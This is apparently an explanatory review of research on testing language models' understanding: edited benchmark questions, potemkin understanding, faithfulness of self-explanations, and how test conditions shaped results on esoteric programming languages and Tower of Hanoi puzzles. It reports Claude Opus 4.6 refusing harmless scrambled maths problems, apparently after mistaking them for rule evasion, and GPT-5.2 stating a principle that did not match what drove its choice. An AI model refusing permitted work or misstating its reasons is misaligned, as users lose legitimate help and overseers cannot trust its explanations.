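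In the test, models were asked to answer with only a letter, which gave them little room to work around a garbled question. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy, but its average loss from the most harmful word-level edits fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results came from the edits. They scored every answer 1 or 0 and split the total variance into two parts:

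Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) is large when the model is consistently right on some questions and wrong on others. V(prompt) is large when it gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. The share due to V(prompt) was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

But each version of a question was run only once, so V(prompt) also includes chance. The imaginary model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would have a V(item) of zero, and the formula would attribute all its variation to the prompt, even though wording doesn't affect the model. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe V(prompt) as an upper limit.

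#### Text in disguise

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) made much more drastic edits to problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. It used 13 reversible changes, such as spelling every word backwards, mixing two problems letter by letter, or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explained how to undo the change wherever that wasn't obvious. The commercial models attempted each problem 8 times and the open models 16 times, so these averages depend less on chance than single runs would.

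GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem. Open models did badly in a different way. Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%, and on the harder disguises some models solved nothing.

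A model must recover the problem before solving it, so these losses could come from either step. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the model must have had trouble reading the grid or used up its limited reasoning space reading it. A tester could separate the two abilities by asking the model to write out the recovered problem and marking that first, much as a comprehension check does for a changed rule.

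#### Two ways of writing five dollars

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used gentler edits on much weaker models. They took 677 grade-school problems and either changed the characters' names or rewrote a number in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5." These are the percentages of problems on which a correct answer became wrong:

| Model | New names | New number format | All edits |
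|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 28.8 |

Han and colleagues counted only flips from right to wrong, so these figures don't show how far accuracy fell. But independent random errors can't fully explain them. If a model has a chance p of getting a question right on each attempt, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The overall rates are all higher than that. The models were also set to pick their most likely next word every time, which removes most of the randomness.

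The researchers then took problems that a model got wrong after an edit and replaced the model's internal activity at the edited words, one layer at a time, with its activity from the original problem. This restored the right answer for 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Models of similar size that fail the same test can therefore fail for different internal reasons. All three models have only 7 or 8 billion weights, so we can't infer much about frontier models from the flip rates or the internal findings.

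#### Edits of increasing strength

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026), Golsefid edited the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic to produce 4,473 versions, most of them graded at five levels of severity. The study tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini, none of which was a frontier model by then. Each model answered the original problems three times as a baseline. Golsefid counted a model as "collapsed" at a level if its accuracy fell below 80% of that baseline.

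The accuracy of the two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never fell sharply under rewording, typos, new formatting, irrelevant sentences or extra background. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.3% on the original problems and 94.7% when irrelevant sentences were added, a weighted average that counts heavier edits more. GPT-4o mini fell from 89% to 68%. Later models therefore do not all show the large losses that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in 2024, although the two studies inserted different sentences.

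All four models did badly when an edit made the problem impossible. If Oliver has 20 kiwis and eats 30, a model should point out that this can't happen, but the three commercial models did so for only 7% to 8% of impossible problems. In most of the remaining cases, they did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, objected 47% of the time. All four were much better at noticing missing information, which they flagged in 92% to 95% of cases. An AI model marked these responses, and Golsefid didn't compare its marks with a person's.

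As in the round-table mistake, the model gives the kind of answer the familiar problem would need. The stronger models had mostly learned to ignore harmless edits, but they still missed an edit that should have changed their response.

Averaged over all types of edit, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at the highest level of editing. Most of that drop came from the impossible problems, all of which were at that level, so the average overstates how much heavy editing reduced accuracy in general.

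All four models' accuracy also collapsed under conflicting instructions, such as an added line telling them to disregard part of the problem. Those failures are harder to interpret because Golsefid counts only the original answer as correct, even though a user who adds an instruction may want the model to follow it.

Overall, the better models of 2025 and early 2026 still lost some accuracy to harmless edits, but usually much less than the weak models did. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones.

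### Removing the right answer from a medical exam

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, edited the answers instead of the question. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers." A clinician checked the results and confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. The models reasoned step by step on both versions:

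| Model | Right on the original (of 68) | Right after the substitution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons through the question should do equally well on both. They take the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar answer patterns. The two models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops.

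The substitution also makes the question harder. A test-taker can answer the original by seeing that one option is better than the rest, but the edited version requires confidence that every remaining option is wrong. A second-best treatment may look acceptable once the best one is gone. No doctors took the two versions, so we don't know how much of the drop is due to the added difficulty. Still, the scores show that a model can pick the right treatment from a list but choose a wrong one when the right one is missing.

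With only 68 questions, the statistical significance of a decline depends on how many answers changed in each direction, as well as on the net loss. DeepSeek-R1 answered six fewer questions correctly after the substitution. If six answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a split that uneven would occur about 3% of the time if changes were equally likely to go either way. If seven became wrong and one became right, the net loss would still be six, but the probability would be about 7%, above the usual 5% limit for significance. Bedi and colleagues used McNemar's test and found that every model's decline was significant, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama 3.3 70B's loss of 26 than for DeepSeek-R1's loss of six.

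### Irrelevant details distract people too

People also make mistakes when a problem contains irrelevant information, and we don't conclude from this that they don't understand subtraction. The mistake is easy to make in the kiwi problem because nearly every number in a school math problem is meant to be used, and the word "but" before "five of them were a bit smaller" suggests that the remark matters. A pupil who subtracts the small kiwis may understand addition well but have guessed wrong about whether to count them.

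One way to test this explanation is to keep the number but change what is said about it. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) pairs each distracting remark with a filler that contains the same number but doesn't suggest a calculation. In the Oliver problem, the filler might say that he picked Sunday's kiwis in row five of the orchard. If a model ignores the row number but subtracts the five small kiwis, it is reacting to what the remark seems to imply, not just to an extra number. Length alone seems to matter little, since padding the problems with harmless text changed accuracy by only 0.4 points when models answered directly and 1.6 points when they reasoned step by step.

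Testing people on the same edited problems would answer the objection most directly, but few researchers have done it. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that new names would not confuse a grade-school student who understood the mathematics, and Golikov and colleagues call their disguises trivial for a person with pen and paper, but neither group tested any people.

Gardner and colleagues did. They took at least 100 items from each of four tests, along with one edited version of each, and answered items that other members of the team had edited:

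| Test | People: original | People: edited | People's drop | Model's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| Matching opinions to claims | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Working out whom a passage refers to | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| Applying a passage to a new situation | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

The human participants were language researchers who knew what sort of edits to expect, so ordinary readers' scores might have dropped more. The drop in human scores roughly measures how much harder the edited items are than the originals. This added difficulty accounts for nearly half of the model's drop on the third test, but almost none of its drop on film reviews.

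However, these edits usually changed the correct answer, so the results show how well people notice changes that matter, not how often they would wrongly subtract the small kiwis. The closest human comparison for a harmless change comes from Lewis and Mitchell's digit puzzles, where moving the blank cell sharply lowered GPT-4's accuracy but didn't lower people's. Moving a blank cell doesn't suggest a wrong calculation, though, as the remark about small kiwis does. Until someone also tests people on the problems with irrelevant remarks, a model's mistakes on them are evidence that it is easily misled, but not that it is more easily misled than a person.

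## Whether what a model says about a task agrees with what it does

Barman and colleagues propose asking a model why things happen and what would happen if they were different, and marking each answer separately. A tester can also check whether the answers are consistent with each other. Someone who grasps a rule should be able to state it and follow it, so if a model states a rule correctly and then breaks it, the mismatch is evidence about its understanding that neither answer would provide alone.

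### Why a few questions are enough for people

A short exam can show whether a person understands a concept, even though it covers very few of the possible questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time.

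In a verse that rhymes ABAB, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Suppose people who get this wrong make one of only two mistakes. They think that neighboring lines rhyme, or that only the second and fourth lines have to. A tester shows them verses with these line endings and asks whether each verse is ABAB:

| Idea of ABAB | out, day, shout, play | out, day, soft, play | blue, day, shoe, play |
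|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | yes |
| Neighboring lines rhyme | no | no | no |
| Only lines 2 and 4 must rhyme | yes | yes | yes |
| Paired lines end in the same two letters | yes | no | no |

The first two verses are enough to test these people, because each human mistake leads to a wrong answer on one of them. Mancoridis and colleagues call such questions a *keystone set*. In their notation, an interpretation f labels each piece of text 1 if it fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and f* is the correct interpretation. S is a keystone set if it is a minimal set for which the following holds for every interpretation f that people might have:

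if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A machine may interpret a concept in ways that people don't. The last row of the table describes a system that compares spellings instead of sounds. It passes both keystone questions but then rejects "blue" and "shoe" as a rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages said to have been only facades. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people can't, an exam designed for people doesn't show whether a model understands it.

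In their opening example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme. According to PPC Land's *AI models fake understanding while failing basic tasks*, the word was "soft," and it had to rhyme with "out." No row of the table accounts for all three answers. A system that went by spelling would have picked a word ending in "ut" and judged that it rhymed.

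### Defining a concept and then using it

To find out how common such cases are, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, define 32 concepts from three domains. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts by judging whether an example fitted, writing an example that met extra conditions, and editing an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting. These are the percentages of wrong answers after a correct definition, from the best model to the worst:

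| Domain | Judging examples | Writing an example | Editing an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 20–33 | 17–67 | 25–58 |
| Game theory | 9–27 | 22–100 | 31–51 |
| Psychological biases | 31–41 | 0–27 | 0–64 |
| Overall | 28 | 40 | 40 |

The published overall figure for judging examples is 55%, which is twice the actual error rate. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate so that 100% would mean guessing, since a coin toss gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong. Some readers objected that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to interpret, and it can mislead people into thinking the models misjudged most of the examples. Some of those readers halved all three overall figures, which is also a mistake because the figures for writing and editing were never doubled.

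A more serious objection is that no people took the test. Students can memorize a definition for an exam without being able to apply it, which is why Hills doesn't count reciting an explanation as understanding. If many people who can define an anapest (two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one) can't pick one out, then a definition isn't a keystone for people either, and the models' failures are ones that people share. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone that required several correct judgments of examples as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples.

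Some of the errors may also have little to do with the concepts. A writing task in game theory could demand a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number is different and a set number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse. Gemini 2.0 failed every writing task in this domain but judged 82% of the game-theory examples correctly, so it may have had more trouble building the tables than grasping the concepts. (There were at most nine such tasks per model.)

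The pattern was reversed for psychological biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples, but it misjudged 31% of the examples it was given to classify. Those came from Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists. A model could therefore reasonably agree with an outvoted psychologist and be marked wrong.

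### Models that mark their own work

Comparing a model with itself also removes the need for an expert's label. Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of the same 32 concepts, then asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether each text was an example. The models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases (the paper reports 22% because it doubles this figure too). The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

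In another version, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. One question asked how two people were related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude correctly answered that they were third cousins, since the brothers' grandchildren are second cousins and these two people are one generation further down. Claude then graded this answer as wrong. The contradiction showed that either the answer or the grade was wrong, but someone would have to work out the family tree to know that it was the grade.

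Across all nine models, the rate of such disagreements was 31%, and o3-mini, which had hardly ever contradicted itself about its examples, disagreed with its own answers 33% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But they also had the models add errors to some answers, and counted it as a failure if a model then accepted the altered version. If the change hadn't made the answer wrong, accepting it was correct.

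*PotARCin* (2026) checks for contradictions more cleanly. It has the model write the rule for each colored-grid puzzle as a computer program. If the program solves the puzzle's own examples, it can serve as the answer key for further examples that the model judges or creates. Models often contradicted programs they had written correctly.

The strongest recent models still sometimes fail to carry out rules they can state. *ICLWorld* (2026) gives AI agents a rule and then a task that is practically impossible without it. On a set of tasks where a video conveyed the rule, GPT-6 Astra answered a multiple-choice question about the rule correctly 97.3% of the time before working on a computer, but then completed only 57.7% of the computer tasks. Before controlling a robot, it answered correctly 98.0% of the time, but then completed only 19.6% of the robot tasks.

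An agent that knows the rule can still misread the screen or fumble an object, so a low success rate doesn't prove that it didn't know the rule. But each task came with three versions of the rule, and GPT-6 Astra completed 75.7% of the computer tasks under one version and only 37.8% under all three. For at least a third of the tasks, it could operate the software well enough to succeed under one version but failed under another. Chance may explain some of those failures, and some versions may have been harder.

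### Right answers for unintended reasons

A model can also give a correct answer but state a rule that the task's designers didn't intend. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside." Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Beger and colleagues asked three models for both the rule and the finished grid, and compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended.

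In one puzzle, the solver must pick the middle color in a row. The models received the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary number for each color. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. Suppose the row is 2 5 8. Each number occurs once, and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. But if the tester renumbers the colors so that the same row becomes 2 9 8, Claude's rule gives 8, while the middle color is 9. Claude's rule fitted all the examples and produced the correct grid, so marking only the grid would not have shown that its rule differed from the intended one.

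When OpenAI's o3 received the puzzles as text and could run code, it solved 75.6% of them, slightly more than the 73% that people had solved in an earlier study. It stated an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of the grids it got right. The share was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lower for Claude Sonnet 4 (19%) and people (7%).

The comparison with people is less certain than it appears. People saw colored pictures and had no numbers to sort, so they couldn't have used Claude's rule. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. If all of those were unintended, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

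When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stated it for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so a score based on finished grids would underestimate their grasp of the rules, whereas it overestimated their grasp when the puzzles were in text.

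All this assumes that a model's stated rule is related to how it got its answer. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the model's grid matched its stated rule, even when the grid was wrong. A tester can check further by giving the model more grids for each rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. A model that had found the intended rule and could apply it reliably would get all ten right. The best openly available model they tested got an average of 63% of grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

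### Predicting a model from its explanation

If an explanation describes what a model's answer depends on, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, with the explanation that Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find.

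Chen and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of related questions on which the model's answer matched what people had inferred from its explanation. They left out questions that the explanation didn't settle. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was 81% when GPT-4 reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained itself afterward. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility were almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.01), so a reader can't identify misleading explanations by how sensible they sound.

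A precision of 84% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, since a reader might have guessed many of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had predictors guess both with and without the explanation. They calculated what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

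If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 0.09/0.30, or 30%, of their errors.

Most of the questions were short profiles, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and each related question changed one or two details. Five AI models served as predictors, and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors. A model's own explanation helped the predictors more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the particular model, beyond sensible commentary on the question.

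However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Its stated principle was the same in both cases, so something else, presumably the victims' sex, determined its choice.

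How much an explanation seems to help also depends on who is predicting. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both people and AI judges. The explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted well without them.

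A tester can also check a proposed explanation by changing the feature it mentions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a short program in which randomNum(10, 2) adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min." When Karvonen and colleagues renamed them "a" and "b," the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, which is strong evidence that Gemma had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

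They then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behavior. The models improved, even on kinds of edits not covered in training. Training them to explain their behavior in their own words gave weaker and mixed results.

### What people can do and what they can explain

What people say about a task doesn't always match what they do either. Philosophers' favorite example is the chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks into males and females. Experts sort about a thousand chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, but reputedly can't say how they do it.

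Expert chick sexers' reputation for being unable to explain their skill is partly undeserved. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar interviewed a man who had sorted millions of chicks, and used his answers to write a short instruction about where to look and which shape to look for. Beginners who read it went from just above chance to about expert level on a set of photographs. An expert who can't explain a skill may just need to be asked better questions, and the same could be true of a model.

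Models can also follow a rule that they fail to identify. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), models had to identify a player's strategy in a game and then continue playing as that player would. They followed the strategy's rule better when they had identified the strategy correctly, but they sometimes followed the rule after naming the wrong strategy or broke it after naming the right one.

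The opposite failing in people is the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In 2002 Keil and Leonid Rozenblit asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets, write out step by step how each one works, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had shown people how little they knew. Ratings for procedures such as baking cookies fell little or not at all. People seem to judge fairly well whether they can carry out a series of steps, but badly whether they know why something works.

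Both examples weaken the assumption that a person who can define a concept must also be able to use it, but they don't show that people would fail the tests Mancoridis and colleagues gave the models. Few people who can explain ABAB would rhyme "out" with "soft," and those who did would probably notice and fix it, whereas GPT-4o recognized its bad rhyme only when asked about it. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people thought aloud while working out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. They did something other than what they had just said they intended 136 times, and corrected 134 of these slips.

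### What a disagreement shows

If what a model says about a task and what it does came from the same understanding of the rule, the two would agree unless something went wrong. A single mismatch may be a slip, like those of the puzzle players. If the mismatch keeps recurring, what the model says and what it does don't come from the same understanding.

The disagreement between GPT-4o's definition of ABAB and its choice of word doesn't show whether it recited the definition with little understanding or understood the scheme but was bad at finding rhymes. The second explanation would fit its correct verdict on its own word. A tester could separate these possibilities by letting the model choose the missing word from a list. If it picked "shout" over "soft" in poem after poem, its difficulty would be in coming up with words.

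Agreement between what a model says and what it does is also limited evidence of understanding, because both can rest on the same mistake, as with the shaman who believed he had willed the coffee to spill. Claude's rule for the middle color agreed with the grid it produced, but both would have been wrong if the colors had been renumbered.

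## What a failure shows: ability and test conditions

Any failed test, like GPT-4o's bad rhyme, can have more than one explanation, because the result depends on the test conditions as well as the model. For example, in March 2026, researchers reported that GPT-5.4 could solve almost no problems in a set of obscure programming languages. In June, with a different set-up, the same model solved 319 of 320 problems in four of those languages.

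### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. Limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue affect performance without changing what the speaker knows. For example, most English speakers can follow "The rat the cat bit died" but lose track of "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died," which only applies the same rule again. With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died.

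The same distinction applies to any ability and how it shows under particular conditions. The psychologist Chaz Firestone extended it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). For example, people see fine detail only at the center of their gaze, while an image-recognition program receives every part of a picture equally sharply. If the two label a picture differently, the cause may be this difference in visual input, and they may be about equally able to recognize objects. Firestone recommends putting people and machines under similar limits before comparing them.

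People can overrate a machine because its performance looks like a person's, as Hans's admirers overrated him. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn that people can also underrate a machine because it differs from a person. People may overlook something in the test that makes a capable model fail, or dismiss a model's successful method because a person would use a different one.

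For example, one research group found that language models did worse than people, and even worse than guessing, at choosing the right verb form in deeply nested sentences like the one about the rat. Andrew Lampinen, in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, pointed out that the people had practiced before the test and the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people. Webb and colleagues similarly argued that GPT-4's trouble with shuffled alphabets came from difficulty with counting.

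### How much a failure should count

Testers could use this kind of argument to excuse any failure, so they need a way to decide how much weight to give it. That depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test.

Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and that a model without the ability fails 95% of the time. The tester can imagine 100 models with the ability and 100 without. Under good conditions, 10 of the capable models fail. Under poor conditions, such as a confusing answer format, 90 of them do. All the numbers are invented:

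| | Good conditions | Poor conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that fail, out of 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Other models that fail, out of 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Chance that a model that failed is capable | 10% (10 of 105) | 49% (90 of 185) |
| Chance that a model that passed is capable | 95% (90 of 95) | 67% (10 of 15) |

The tester began by putting the probability that the model has the ability at 50%. A failure under good conditions lowers that estimate to 10%, but a failure under poor conditions barely changes it.

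It is better to improve poor test conditions than to repeat the test under them. Even if the failures were independent, the tester would need 42 in a row to learn as much as from one failure under good conditions. They usually aren't independent, because whatever made a capable model fail the first time is still there the second time.

In practice, nobody knows how often a capable model would fail. Comprehension checks and human scores give some idea, but the best evidence is a set of conditions in which the same model succeeds, as was found with the programming languages.

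### The same model at 0% and at 100%

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used 80 programming problems that ranged from adding two numbers to textbook algorithms. The best models solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. Sharma and Chopra then asked five models to solve the same problems in five esoteric languages, which are strange by design. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single symbol, which mostly move along a row of cells and raise or lower the number in one cell by 1. A Whitespace program consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play.

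The code-sharing site GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. The models could therefore have seen few examples of Brainfuck or Shakespeare in training, though the prompt included each language's documentation. As with addition in base 9, the models had to solve the same problem under different rules for writing the answer.

The highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached by solving 9 of the 80 problems in Befunge-98, where programs are laid out on a grid. It solved at most 5 in Brainfuck, and no model solved any in Whitespace. All the solved problems came from the easiest quarter. Showing the models three solved examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and giving them eight attempts at each problem helped little. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the low scores reflected "a real capability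 ceiling."

In June they published a sequel with a third author, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. This time the models worked more as a programmer would. They left out one language, Unlambda, because its interpreter (the program that runs the code) was too slow. In the other four, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, including all 80 in Whitespace. The two set-ups differed in many ways at once:

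| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One answer, or up to five rounds of correction | Any number of drafts, then up to three submissions |
| Running the code | Testers ran it between rounds | The model could run it whenever it liked |
| Feedback from the official tests | Expected and actual output, if there were rounds of correction | Only the number of tests passed |
| Memory | Each problem on its own | One session for all 80, with files to keep and reuse |
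| Other programming languages | Only code in the esoteric language | Allowed as a way of producing that code |
| Surrounding software | A plain connection to the model | A coding harness, such as OpenAI's Codex |

The model saw less of the official tests in June than in March's correction rounds, so feedback on those tests can't explain the improvement.

#### Programs that write programs

The strongest models often avoided writing Brainfuck themselves and instead wrote Python programs to generate it, which Sharma and colleagues call *metaprogramming*. To print the letter A, whose code number is 65, a Brainfuck program can raise a cell to 65 with 65 plus signs and then print it. It is easy to lose count while typing them, but a line of Python can output exactly 65, and the model can save that line and reuse it for other letters. On one early problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters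 of Brainfuck by hand, and the program failed. Although nothing in the prompt had suggested it, the model then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test.

The researchers then barred the two best models from metaprogramming and changed nothing else. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. Python wasn't essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems when it had to generate the Brainfuck code with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

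GPT-5.4's best result in Brainfuck rose from 5 in March to 29 with an interpreter, files and unlimited drafts, and then to 79 when it could also generate code. So roughly a third of the gain came from the better working conditions and two thirds from generating code.

Writing a working generator requires knowing what each Brainfuck command does to the cells. So GPT-5.4 must have understood how a program's output depends on its commands, at least by the end of its session, and its difficulty was keeping thousands of symbols in order. The March test correctly measured the ability to write Brainfuck in one go, without running it. But a low score on that test is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the language, because a model that did understand it would usually fail too.

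The models' training data may have included some Brainfuck and the idea of generating it. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were completely new to the models.

#### Failures that remained

Better conditions did not help every model. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% across the four languages in June and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7%, though all six models were within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified. To find out what the weaker ones lacked, the researchers gave them written advice to use generators, based mainly on what Opus 4.6 had done. In a further test they added working Python code for common jobs, such as printing a number, but no solutions to the problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

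| Model | June set-up | With advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use the machinery but could not build it, and telling them to build it made little difference. Haiku 4.5 failed even with an interpreter, advice and code. Its failure is much stronger evidence of a missing ability than GPT-5.4's was in March, because those aids rule out most other explanations.

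### Following a procedure for a thousand steps

An earlier dispute was also about the difference between knowing a method and carrying it out by hand. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disc at a time and never with a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move. They did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number grew. This happened at about the same point when the prompt included the procedure for solving the puzzle, which the Apple team took as a sign that the models were poor at following logical steps.

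Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as an author. Lawsen pointed out that the Apple team had marked models wrong on some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. Lawsen also argued that models had stopped on the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long, and that they could write a correct program to print the moves.

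The point about impossible puzzles is right, so the scores on those puzzles don't measure ability. The point about length is weaker, because a bare list of 1,023 moves would fit several times over into the 64,000 tokens (word fragments) that the models could produce. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model can write one from memory. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that contained mistakes.

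A small error rate could explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it solves the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake in 88% of attempts with seven discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. This can't be the full explanation, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a river crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Its training data probably included far more examples of the Tower of Hanoi.

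In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues tested execution separately by giving models a plan and all the facts it required, so that a model only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Even models that were nearly perfect on a single step went wrong over many steps. Models also became more likely to make a mistake when they could see their earlier ones. Reasoning before each answer mostly removed that effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than a thousand steps.

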